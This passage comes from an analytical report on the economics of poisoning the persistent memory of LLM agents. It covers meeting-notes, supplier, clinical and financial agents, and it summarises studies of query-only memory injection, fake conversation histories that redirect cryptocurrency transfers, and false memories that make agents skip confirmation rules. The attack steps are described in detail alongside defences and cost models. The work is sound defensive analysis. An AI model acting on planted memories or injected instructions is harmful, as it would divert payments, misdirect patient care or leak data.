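None of these demonstrations included an estimate of the monetary value of what the attacker obtained, so comparing the value of different agents still requires invented figures. Suppose a company has one agent that drafts meeting notes for all 2,000 employees and another that approves changes to supplier records for a purchasing team of five. An attacker could plant a memory entry that makes the notes agent send copies to an outside address, or one that makes the supplier agent accept a particular change of bank details without a confirming phone call.

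| | Meeting-notes agent | Supplier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employees served | 2,000 | 5 |
| Sessions per month | 8,000 | 10 |
| Success rate per session | 2% | 2% |
| Expected successes per month | 160 | 0.2 |
| Average gain per success | $10 | $40,000 |
| Expected gain per month | $1,600 | $8,000 |

Only one stolen note in 500 contains anything the attacker can sell, and it sells for $5,000, so the average note is worth $10. The supplier agent handles far fewer sessions than the notes agent but is worth five times as much. The notes agent has greater reach, so a planted entry can affect more people and sessions, which gives the attacker more opportunities. The supplier agent has greater authority. It can make a costly decision without anyone else's approval, so each successful attack is worth more.

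The order can change with the attacker. A competitor bidding for the same contracts might value each useful note at $50,000, which would make the notes agent worth $16,000 a month, twice as much as the supplier agent. A thief who has no use for business secrets and knows no one who would buy them gets nothing from the notes agent, however many meetings it covers.

The order also depends on how much authority the supplier agent has. If an employee reviews its decisions and catches nine out of ten false changes, the agent's expected value drops to $800 a month, half that of the notes agent. Some products include such a check. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, according to Staufer and colleagues, though automatically triggered ones can run without it.

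An attacker can also use an agent's reach to gain authority the agent itself lacks. The notes agent can't change a supplier's bank account, but it might write in the minutes that the finance department has agreed to a change. If the supplier agent accepts minutes as evidence, the attacker can influence it through them. This may be easier than attacking the supplier agent directly, because anyone invited to a call can say things that the notes agent will record. The company might consider the notes agent low-risk because its permissions are limited, without considering who relies on its notes.

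### Stolen credentials as an alternative

An intruder with an employee's password can read documents and approve suppliers directly. Doing the same by planting an entry in an agent's memory seems indirect and less reliable, since the agent may never retrieve the entry or may ignore it.

MemoryTrap supports this objection. The hostile script already ran with the user's permissions, so it could presumably have copied the user's keys and source code immediately. A thief would have little reason to alter the agent's memory and wait for the user to follow bad advice. The objection also applies to AgentCore's excessive permissions if the attacker needs stolen credentials to control the first agent.

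The objection is weaker against Unit 42's attack, where the attacker had no password at the start and only needed a user to have the chatbot open a link. A fair comparison includes the cost of getting a password and the chance that the stolen login works. Suppose either method could lead to the $40,000 supplier fraud. A stolen login costs $500 to obtain and use, and succeeds 30% of the time. A planted entry costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time. Ignoring punishment, the attacker would net an average of $11,500 from the login and $750 from the planted entry. The login remains the better choice unless its success rate falls to about 3%.

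The result depends heavily on the planted entry's success rate. At MemGhost's adjusted rate of about 47% against OpenClaw, the planted entry's expected net gain would be $18,750, well above the login's. But a company's spam filters and its agent's existing memories would probably lower that rate. For now, a thief who can get a working login at a reasonable price will usually make more from it than from a planted entry.

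An employee's login still isn't always a substitute for control of the agent's memory. An agent may have access to several departments' systems, while any one employee's password opens only some of them. The agent also acts from its usual location under its usual identity, so a security team looking for strange logins may see nothing wrong. Faizan similarly argues that an attacker who poisons memory doesn't need to steal credentials or exploit software.

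An intruder can also use both methods. Someone with a stolen password could plant a memory entry to keep some influence after the company discovers the theft and cuts off access. This might work as in MemoryTrap, where a script that ran once changed the agent's behaviour even after the computer restarted. An ordinary hidden program would serve the same purpose and give the intruder more control. A memory entry might last longer if security software looks for malicious programs and ignores plain text, but Cisco didn't compare the two.

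## What control of a clinical agent's memory is worth

How much a clinical agent's memory is worth to an attacker depends on what the agent does and whether anyone can profit from its mistakes.

### What clinical agents do

Hospitals have adopted AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The survey counted AI tools of all kinds, not only agents, so it doesn't show how many could act on their own or had persistent memory.

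There is less evidence about agents themselves. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, catalogued 29 of them and found that early deployments were mostly administrative. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had been tested prospectively for its effect on care. The catalogue mentions memory for only two, Google's diagnostic system AMIE and a Zocdoc scheduling assistant that remembers patients' preferences. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* and concluded that most research still takes place in benchmarks and controlled tests.

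The newest commercial products do four kinds of work, with different risks. One is record retrieval, in which the agent finds and summarizes what the chart already contains. Oracle, which sells electronic health record systems, added this kind of chart review to its Clinical AI Agent in August 2026. If the agent's memory is false, a doctor may see the wrong patient's results.

Documentation agents add new material to the patient's chart. According to a March announcement by Oracle (2026), its agent drafts hospital progress notes partly from the notes of previous days. If a clinician signs a note without noticing a false statement, that statement could reappear in later drafts, even when the agent has no memory of its own.

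An advice agent suggests what to do. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 54% of hospitals used AI for clinical decision support and 41% used it to recommend treatments, although these figures include older predictive software. Epic, the largest supplier of health record systems to American hospitals, launched Ergo Visit in August 2026. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* describes it as several AI tools that work together to support decisions before, during and after a visit.

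Ordering agents prepare prescriptions, tests or referrals. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that Oracle added automated order creation in February 2026. Oracle says its agents keep clinicians in control, so a false memory would usually have to mislead a person as well as the agent. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of check in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. In their example, an agent prepares medication changes when a patient leaves hospital, and a clinician must approve them before the agent updates the medication list.

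Agents are also gaining authority. Epic's Agent Factory, announced in March 2026, lets anyone on a health system's staff configure an agent without writing code. In October, Epic gave its agents a way to read information and perform tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Some agents already work without waiting for a request. At Ochsner Health, agents continuously review primary care patient lists (*Agentic AI in Dermatology*).

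### Why staff might share one memory

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) assume that doctors, nurses and other staff share one agent memory, because one person's queries can help the agent answer another's. For example, once an agent that writes code to search the patient database has worked out how to calculate the length of a stay in intensive care, it can reuse the method whenever anyone asks about another patient. If the agent kept a separate memory for each user, it would have to work out the method again for each of them.

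Several clinicians also treat the same patient, and they increasingly use the same agent. Oracle built its agent for physicians and extended it to nurses in September 2026, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*. In its August announcement, Oracle (2026) said its agents share context across workflows. This doesn't establish that they share persistent memory, since they might only be reading the same chart.

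A hospital could let all its staff share methods, such as a tested database query, through a common memory while keeping anything about a named patient out of it. Goh and colleagues recommend separate session memory for each logged-in user of a patient-facing chatbot.

### Planting entries by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on agents with a shared memory. The attacker has an ordinary account and can't open the memory store or change other people's questions. In a hospital, the attacker could be an employee or someone using an employee's stolen login.

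The attacked agents store past questions together with the reasoning used to answer them. For each new question, the agent retrieves the most similar old ones and uses their reasoning as a model. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why B's record is the right one to use. The agent repeats this explanation as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange.

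The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent now has its own earlier answer as an example, so it needs less persuasion to repeat the mistake. After several rounds, the memory contains a normal-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks something similar, the agent is likely to retrieve that entry.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on agents for health records, online shopping and general knowledge. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later test questions triggered the attacker's reasoning. The health-record agent, running on GPT-4, followed the false reasoning in 57.0% of tests that swapped one patient for another and 90.0% of those that swapped one drug for another. These were database search errors, and the agent couldn't prescribe, so a wrong answer would harm a patient only if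 a clinician acted on it.

Harmless records from other users gave some protection. In tests on three pairs of patients, raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate of patient swaps from 68.9% to 31.1%. Drug swaps fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so records about other people compete more strongly with the planted ones. An earlier attack can also hinder a later one. For one patient pair, the success rate was 30% when an earlier attack had poisoned the memory, compared with 50% in a clean memory.

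Screening queries with GPT-4o worked well only when its instructions described the kind of attack to look for. With those instructions, it caught 131 of 135 patient-swap queries. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries, which would make the agent almost unusable.

Dong and colleagues argue that attackers could get around separate memories for each user by taking over accounts. But an attacker would then have to take over the account of each clinician they wanted to mislead, which is harder than using any one account on a system with shared memory. As evidence that memory sharing is common, they cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but that setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training and doesn't give one user's memories to another.

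### When the memory already contains correct answers

Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA on a health-record agent whose memory already held some correct answers. Their study is a January 2026 preprint, and its code is in a repository named for a university course project. They used one pair of patients, 50 versions of the false explanation, and one question: how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was. In the basic test, the agent's memory started empty. The attacker sent the agent two queries, and the researchers then asked the question normally.

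They repeated the test with six earlier entries in memory: four general health queries and two correct answers to other questions about the same patient. In the last two rows of the table, the attacker sent four queries instead of two, and the agent retrieved more memories for each question. "Written" is the study's injection success rate, which also depends on what the agent retrieves while the attacker is planting the entry.

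| Memory and retrieval | GPT-4o-mini: written | GPT-4o-mini: attack succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B: written | Llama 3.1 8B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, up to 3 retrieved | 100% | 62% | 100% | 52.94% |
| Six earlier entries, 3 retrieved | 26.67% | 6.67% | 99.95% | 0% |
| Six earlier entries, 5 retrieved | 50% | 20% | 93.94% | 13.33% |
| Six earlier entries, 10 retrieved | 100% | 38% | 97.87% | 27.27% |

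Six correct entries were enough to stop most of the attacks, but they affected the two models differently. GPT-4o-mini usually failed to store the false reasoning. The agent retrieved the entries that needed the fewest character changes to match the new question, which favoured the correct entries about the same patient. Llama stored almost every attack but never acted on one, perhaps because it followed the correct examples.

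Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference when the agent retrieved three memories. Retrieving more memories helped the attacker. With six earlier entries and four planted ones, an agent that retrieved ten may have retrieved its entire memory. The last row is therefore weak evidence about a hospital system that has to choose ten entries from thousands.

The number of records in an agent's memory could matter less to an attack's success than whether they concern the targeted patient. Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be very difficult in real systems with millions of records, and they may be right. But Dong and colleagues' patient swaps still worked 31% of the time with 100 harmless queries in memory, none of which mentioned the targeted patient. In Sunil and colleagues' newer study, six entries cut success to under 7%, and two of them were correct entries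 about the targeted patient. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and retrieval methods, and Dong and colleagues sent many more attack queries. If relevant records protect the agent, a patient with a long history in its memory would be harder to target than a new one.

The test was also small, which leaves some doubt about the exact rates. The reported 6.67% can't be a share of 50 attempts, so the researchers presumably left some out. Both models date from 2024, but newer ones won't necessarily be safer. In Dong and colleagues' shopping tests, replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o raised the attack's success rate from 77.4% to 98.9%. The general finding fits that of Yang and colleagues, whose attacks were weaker in a filled memory but still worked on most systems.

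### A defence that trusted the attacker

Sunil and colleagues also built two defences. One screens incoming questions for suspicious phrases, sometimes using a language model, and checks the code the agent writes in response. The other gives each proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1 and stores only those with high scores. It lowers the scores as entries age and stops the agent from retrieving entries whose scores fall below a threshold.

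The researchers ran both defences together against 101 queries that tried to redirect one patient's data to another. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory layer rejected all 23 entries that reached it. This kept out false entries, but the agent stored nothing and so got no benefit from having a memory.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 proposed entries and gave each a perfect score of 1.0. Of the 82, 54 were malicious. In a simulation of retrieval, the trust filter, which had a threshold of 0.5, would have let all of them through.

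In each run, the same model served as both the agent and its guard, so if one accepted an explanation, the other could easily accept it too. The trust score also used the correct answers supplied with the dataset, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new question. Even with those answers, the defence stored more malicious entries than harmless ones. The experiment didn't measure how often the stored entries would later mislead a clinician.

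Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claimed change of patient identity against a trusted database before storing it. Hospitals already keep an index of patient numbers, so this should be fairly easy. The check wouldn't catch a false statement about a patient's usual dose.

### Altered guidelines and injected advice

Two other studies examined how easily false medical information influences a model, but neither tested persistent memory. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 500 simulated hospital cases. For each case, the model had to choose between a genuine guideline and a copy with one deliberate alteration. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

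The models were worst at noticing changes that could hurt patients. They chose the altered guideline 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning, compared with 11.9% when it carried an outdated version label. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two guidelines as equivalent. Accuracy also fell from 82.3% when the genuine guideline came first to 36.7% when the altered one did.

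A planted memory might gain a similar advantage if the agent's search ranked it first. The study can't confirm this because its models had no memory, retrieval or working tools. A real agent would also rarely have to choose between two nearly identical guidelines.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Partway through each conversation, they secretly added instructions or fabricated evidence to the patient's message. The models gave the intended unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 trials. In a small follow-up with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the attack led the models to recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

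In 75 of the 108 main trials, the manipulated recommendation was still present two turns later. Lee and colleagues call this persistence, but it happened within a single conversation, so it doesn't show that a model would carry the advice into a new session. The attacker also had to alter messages on their way to the model, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser.

### Harm that earns nothing

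Suppose a poisoned memory leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. Treatment, compensation and lost earnings might come to $2 million, and money wouldn't cover all the harm. But a thief who spent $500 on the attack would lose that $500, because nobody pays the thief for the injury.

A higher success rate raises the victim's expected loss, but the thief's expected gain remains zero. If every successful attack caused such an injury, which greatly exaggerates the danger, the victim's expected loss per attempt would be about $133,000 at the 6.67% success rate that Sunil and colleagues measured with earlier entries in memory. At the 62% rate for an empty memory, it would be $1.24 million, about nine times as much.

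Unlike a saboteur, a thief needs a way to turn control of the agent into money. The examples in the following table are invented, and their losses include only direct financial costs.

| Use of the planted entry | Financial loss | Attacker's gain | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prescription | $2,000,000 | $0 | Nobody |
| Copying 10,000 patient records | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | A thief with a buyer |
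| Adding $20 to each of 5,000 bills | $100,000 | up to $100,000 | The clinic, or staff paid by billing |
| Diverting 1,000 opioid tablets | $500 | $20,000 | Someone who can collect and sell them |
| Recommending a supplement to 2,000 patients | $12,000 | $6,000 | The seller |

When records are stolen, the hospital spends money mainly on notifying patients, investigating the theft and settling claims, and none of that money goes to the thief. In opioid diversion, by contrast, the thief gains more than the hospital loses, because the tablets are cheap to replace but sell for high prices on the street. Patients who miss their pain relief and people who become addicted bear much of the harm.

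**Selling data** requires an agent that can read records and send them out. Epic's new connections to other software could provide a way to send them if a hospital gives an agent broad permissions. But a planted memory entry can copy only the records that come up in the agent's work. If an agent handles 50 patients a day and the entry works 2% of the time, the thief gets one record a day and needs more than 27 years to collect 10,000. If a large hospital group shares the memory and runs 20,000 sessions a day, collecting that many takes 25 days. An intruder with direct access to the database could copy them all much sooner.

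**Billing fraud** doesn't benefit an outsider, because the insurer pays whoever submits the claim. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes from patient charts, so a false memory that favours expensive codes could keep adding small overcharges to many bills. But a dishonest clinic could choose the higher codes itself, and poisoning its own agent would mainly give it something else to blame. An employee whose pay depends on billing but who can't change the agent's settings has a better reason to poison its memory. Oracle has clinicians review suggested codes before submission, which helps only if the reviewer isn't the one committing the fraud.

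**Drug diversion** requires an agent that prepares orders and a person who can obtain the drugs. A false history in the agent's memory might make an order look routine to the clinician who approves it, but a pharmacy still has to dispense the drugs and someone has to collect them. This limits the crime mostly to insiders and their accomplices. Insiders already have the kind of account that MINJA needs, so they can plant the false history easily, but pharmacy records make them easier to catch than a thief in another country.

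Lee and colleagues' experiments included a product that somebody could profit from promoting, red ginseng. Their attacks got the models to recommend it in all 45 ginseng trials, and the recommendation persisted in 41. A ginseng seller could gain from this even if the patient came to no harm, while a recommendation of thalidomide would probably earn an outsider nothing. The seller's gain is still small. In the table, one patient in ten buys the product and the seller makes $30 on each sale.

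### Turning harm into a ransom

In February 2024, attackers extorted Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that processes payments between American insurers and healthcare providers. They used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that didn't require a second login step. They copied patient data and then encrypted the company's systems, which disrupted pharmacies and left many hospitals unable to submit claims.

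UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, confirmed the payment to the US Senate in May 2024 and said that protecting patients' information had guided his decision. The company put its costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. That total excludes losses to hospitals and patients. After the payment, another criminal group claimed to hold the stolen data and demanded more money.

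The attackers received less than 1% of the loss they caused. A victim has no reason to pay for harm that has already happened, so the most it should pay is

R = L(refuse) − L(pay),

where R is the largest ransom worth paying and the two terms are the further losses the victim expects if it refuses and if it pays. The attacker's bargaining power depends on the difference between them.

Suppose a ransomware attack costs a hospital $1 million a day, and the hospital can restore its systems in 20 days from backups or in 12 days with the attacker's key. Paying the ransom would avoid eight days of disruption, so the hospital might pay up to $8 million.

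If an attacker poisons a clinical agent's memory, the hospital can switch the agent off and have staff do the work. Say the agent saves $20,000 a day and checking its memory takes ten days. The interruption costs $200,000, which is the most a perfect remedy could be worth. The attacker might offer to sell a list of the planted entries, but the hospital couldn't know whether the list was complete. It would have to check the rest of the memory anyway, so buying the list would save very little of the $200,000.

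Data theft also gives an attacker more bargaining power than a poisoned memory. A hospital can switch off an agent with a poisoned memory, but that doesn't bring back stolen records, and the attacker can prove the theft by showing a few of them. A planted memory entry could help the attacker steal records, but the threat to publish them would be the same however they were stolen. Someone who already has broad access to a healthcare organization's network, as the Change Healthcare attackers did, would usually earn more by copying and encrypting data than by altering an agent's memory.

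Memory poisoning would give an extortionist more power if the false information had spread into signed clinical notes. Switching off the agent would leave those notes in place, and doctors might already be relying on them. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. A hospital without an audit trail might have to review every chart the agent had touched. At $20 a chart, reviewing 50,000 would cost $1 million, and a reliable list of the altered charts would be worth almost as much to the hospital.

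The hospital would still have only the attacker's word that the list was reliable, and an omission could injure a patient. It would probably have to review the charts even after paying, so it would have little reason to pay. A gang that made this threat would also be admitting that it had endangered patients, and the police might pursue it harder than they would an ordinary data thief.

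## What control of a financial agent's memory is worth

A false entry in a financial agent's memory may lead the agent to pay a thief directly, whereas one in a clinical agent's memory can injure a patient without earning anyone money. But some financial agents can't make payments, and victims can sometimes get their money back.

### Who can move the money

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that buy, sell and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent makes recommendations, and people carry out every transaction. A supervised agent can make types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions under a general policy, and people review its work periodically. A fully autonomous agent runs a portfolio or financial operation to meet goals that people set.

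The table compares four jobs that a company or individual might give an agent.

| Job | Who moves the money | Typical limits | Can the victim reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | The user | The user's own judgement | Depends on how the user paid |
| Trading shares | The agent, inside a brokerage account | The sum the customer delegates | The customer can trade back, but at the new price |
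| Paying suppliers | The agent, or an employee who approves its payments | Approval thresholds, lists of known accounts | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Holding cryptocurrency | The agent, through a digital wallet | Spending limits, lists of approved addresses | No, unless the recipient returns it |

An attacker who poisons an AI financial adviser's memory profits only if the user follows the adviser's recommendation. The attacker must also be selling the recommended product or already own the recommended investment.

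Trading agents became available to ordinary investors in 2026. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood began a trial in which customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. An agent that only has permission to trade can lose a customer's money but can't transfer it to a thief.

An agent that pays suppliers can send money to a thief if it can choose or change the receiving account. Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies let agents set the account without approval, because the payments run through the companies' own accounting systems. Mao and colleagues focus on blockchains and online payment protocols and say little about traditional bank payments.

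A company that notices a fraudulent bank transfer quickly has a fair chance of stopping it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reports that it tried to have stolen money frozen in 3,574 domestic cases in 2025. Banks froze $507 million of the roughly $833 million lost, or 61%. The rate for all diverted payments is presumably lower, since many victims report too late. Frozen money also hasn't necessarily gone back to its owner.

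Cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed, but agents still hold fairly little cryptocurrency. In 2025, agents built with ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework, together managed over $25 million. Newer payment systems let agents pay for things like a single data request. Mao and colleagues found that the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, was in live use by early 2026, and that Coinbase's x402 had early adopters. Several rival standards were still drafts or proposals. An attacker could plant a preference for a worthless paid data service in an agent's memory, but would have to run the service to collect the fees.

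### A false memory that redirected a transfer

ElizaOS keeps its whole conversation history in one database, shared across users and apps, and gives the model past exchanges when the agent acts. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use this history to steal cryptocurrency.

The study's first attack was an ordinary prompt injection that didn't use memory. Someone replied to the agent on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to "my other account". The agent sent the ether, first on Sepolia, a test network where the currency is worthless, and then on the real network. This was the only attack in the study that moved real money.

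The researchers then marked replies as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them, which stopped the attack. But the attack worked again when the history contained a recent genuine transfer by the agent's owner. The attacker's request now resembled something the agent had already done, so even a true memory could help an attacker.

For the memory attack, the researchers sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. It contained a fake conversation in ElizaOS's own format, followed by an innocent question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the entire message. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer ether, it sent the ether to the attacker's address. The attacker needed no access to the database and no contact with the victim. The transfer took place on Sepolia, a test network where ether has no monetary value.

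In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent for Cosmos, a different blockchain system. When a user asked for a transfer on a test network, the agent again paid the attacker. This attack is much harder because the attacker must first break into the database or work for the company that runs it. Patlan and colleagues consider a break-in feasible because many ElizaOS agents use online storage.

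ElizaOS keeps private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers from a wallet, where the language model can't read them. If the keys are also stored apart from the conversation history, an intruder may be able to change the history but not steal a key. The intruder could then get transfers signed by altering the agent's memory, which would probably be unnecessary if the key could be stolen.

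Neither memory attack has a reported success rate. Patlan and colleagues measured the risk separately with CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and 500 attacks. Against the most advanced model they tested, false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time, while prompt injections with the same core wording almost never did. But the benchmark puts the false memory directly into the model's context, so the 55.1% measures only how often the agent acts on a false memory once it has been retrieved.

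Some versions of the test told the agent to ask the user before making any financial transaction. Agents often went ahead without asking when the false memory was persuasive, and some of these memories recorded the action as already approved. A confirmation rule is weak if a false memory can lead the model to ignore it. Patlan and colleagues suggest fixing a list of approved addresses in the software, or asking for confirmation through a separate channel such as a phone notification. Either would probably have blocked the redirected transfers, but both are inconvenient for people who often pay new addresses.

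Training a small open model on blockchain tasks that included false memories also reduced how often it followed them, from 85.1% of simple tests to 1.7%. The test attacks resembled those used in training, so a new type of attack might work more often.

How much a thief could make by controlling a financial agent's memory depends on how soon somebody complains. An agent that sends 50 transfers of $200 a day handles $10,000, but some of the intended recipients would probably ask about missing money within hours. One large transfer that nobody expects to arrive immediately may be worth more than many small ones.

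### False holdings in a trading agent's records

A trading agent needs a record of what it owns. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that record is false. They gave two agents $5,000 each and replayed one October's prices for about 100 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. One, the adaptive agent, chose its own tools and steps, while the other, the procedural agent, followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade order.

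The researchers periodically added false trades to the files where the agents stored their positions. The entries showed an agent selling its holdings and buying other stocks, with realistic times and prices. In a separate test, the researchers left the files unchanged and falsified the live data an agent received when it checked its holdings.

| What the researchers falsified | Agent | Monthly return without attack | Monthly return with attack |
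|---|---|---|---|
| Stored positions | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Stored positions | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Live reading of positions | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Live reading of positions | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% |

With false stored positions, the adaptive agent ended the month about $297 worse off than without the attack, and the procedural agent about $58 worse off. The $58 difference may be partly noise, because the procedural agent's return varied a little between the two tests even without an attack. The simulation left out trading fees, and one month is a short time to judge an investment strategy.

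The 61% loss came from the live readings, so it isn't evidence about persistent memory. The readings kept showing the procedural agent shares it had already sold, so it sold them again. Because it could sell borrowed shares, it built a very large bet on falling prices while the market rose. The readings kept showing the adaptive agent a holding of zero, so it bought more each time, which happened to raise its return.

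Changing the stored positions, as in the Cosmos experiment, requires access to the agent's files. Much of the adaptive agent's $297 shortfall was profit it would otherwise have made, and none of the money went to the attacker. That might satisfy a rival who wanted the agent's owner to lose money, but a thief would have to steer the agent into trades that someone else could profit from.

### Why controlled orders aren't profit

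False information can change market values by far more than the person spreading it gains. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in market value within three minutes, but the hackers did not collect that sum.

Wang and Saxena examined the same problem for trading agents. Their attacker can only post false news where an agent will read it, so the study tests false information in the agent's current context, not in its stored memory. The study still helps in judging a memory attack, because a planted memory entry might lead to the same trade.

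The main test agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. False news changed its decision in 62% of runs, while text that tried to give the agent orders changed it in 14%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision every time. Larger models were misled less often, but false news still changed GPT-5's decision in 45% of a smaller set of tests.

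Removing either the named source or the sense of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. A memory system that condenses what it stores might remove the same details. A planted report of an overnight arrest could also look odd when the agent retrieves it three weeks later, because the news is no longer urgent.

In a two-month simulation, the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news led it to place orders worth about $16,000. The attacker controlled what the agent did with this money but didn't receive it, because it went to whoever sold the shares. The agent got shares worth almost as much as it spent.

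Repeated false good news left the agents' owners $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock, Micron, rose sharply. The owners also carried much more risk than they had chosen. Whether they made or lost money depended on the market, and the attacker gained nothing in either case.

An attacker who knows the agents' orders are coming could profit by front-running them, buying shares first and selling after the agents push up the price. Wang and Saxena estimate the profit at about $10 per agent, or 0.06% of the $16,000 in orders. They didn't measure this profit, and the attacker in their experiments had no capital or brokerage account.

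The $10 comes from a standard model of how orders move prices,

Δp = λ × Q,

where Δp is the change in price, Q the number of shares bought and λ the effect of each share. Wang and Saxena use a λ of about 10⁻⁷ for a thinly traded stock. If that means dollars per share bought, an agent that buys 16,000 shares at $1 each raises the price by 0.16 cents. Across all 16,000 shares, this comes to at most about $26. At $10 a share and the same λ, the agent buys only 1,600 shares and the total falls to about 26 cents. The estimate of $10 therefore seems to fit a very cheap stock, or one whose price moves more easily. Wang and Saxena expect less from the larger companies in their simulation.

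Suppose the attacker's research, trading costs and expected penalty total $20,000. If the attacker gains $10 from each agent that responds to the news, 2,000 agents must respond for the attacker to break even. If 62% of the agents that receive the news respond, it has to reach about 3,200.

An attacker with money to invest might need fewer agents. When many agents buy together, every share the attacker already owns rises in value. In the $1 stock, 100 agents would raise the price by 16 cents. An attacker with 10,000 shares would gain $1,600 on paper, or $16 per agent, and one with 100,000 shares would gain $16,000. But the second attacker has put $100,000 at risk and has to sell all those shares before the price falls back. Wang and Saxena leave open how many agents would make the attack worthwhile, and the number depends on the attacker's capital as well as the stock.

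Memory poisoning is poorly suited to this scheme. A single post can reach thousands of agents at once, but a planted entry usually has to enter each agent's memory separately, and each agent then retrieves it when its work brings up the subject. If 2,000 agents buy on different days, the price can fall back between their orders. The attacker also trades through a broker who normally knows the attacker's identity, and so probably faces a higher risk of punishment than someone who collects through other people's bank accounts.

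### A false bank account that lasts through several invoices

Diverting supplier payments is much simpler. In an invented example, a company's agent pays a supplier $20,000 every week. An attacker emails a document stating that the supplier has changed banks. In one attempt out of 20, the agent stores the attacker's account number as a fact and then uses it for every payment. A real agent would probably be less consistent, because agents in the MemoryDojo tests often ignored what they had retrieved.

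The supplier waits about a month before asking about the missing payments. By then the agent has sent five payments, totaling $100,000, to the attacker's account. The bank freezes the latest one, but the other $80,000 is gone. Accomplices who move the money keep a quarter of that, which leaves the attacker with $60,000.

If the agent had used the false account only once, the attacker would have kept $15,000. Persistence quadruples the gain from a successful attack to $60,000. With a 5% chance of success, an attempt earns $3,000 on average, or $2,500 after expenses if it costs $500.

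Now suppose the company caps total payments to any new account at $30,000 until an employee approves more. The first payment goes through, but the second would exceed the cap, so an employee reviews it and discovers the fraud. Only a week has passed, so assume the bank can still freeze the first payment half the time. On average, the attacker keeps $7,500 from each successful attack.

With a call-back check, an employee phones the supplier before the agent makes its first payment to a new account. The example assumes this catches 95% of false changes. If the check misses one and there is no cap, the agent pays all five invoices to the attacker.

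| Controls | Diverted if the attack works | Attacker keeps | Chance of success | Average gain per attempt | Net gain after $500 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $60,000 | 5% | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Payment cap | $20,000 | $7,500 | 5% | $375 | −$125 |
| Call-back check | $100,000 | $60,000 | 0.25% | $150 | −$350 |
| Both | $20,000 | $7,500 | 0.25% | $19 | −$481 |

Either control alone makes the attack unprofitable at this cost per attempt. If software cuts the cost to $50, the attacker makes an average of $325 per attempt when only the cap is in place and $100 when only the call-back is. With both in place, the attacker still loses about $31 per attempt.

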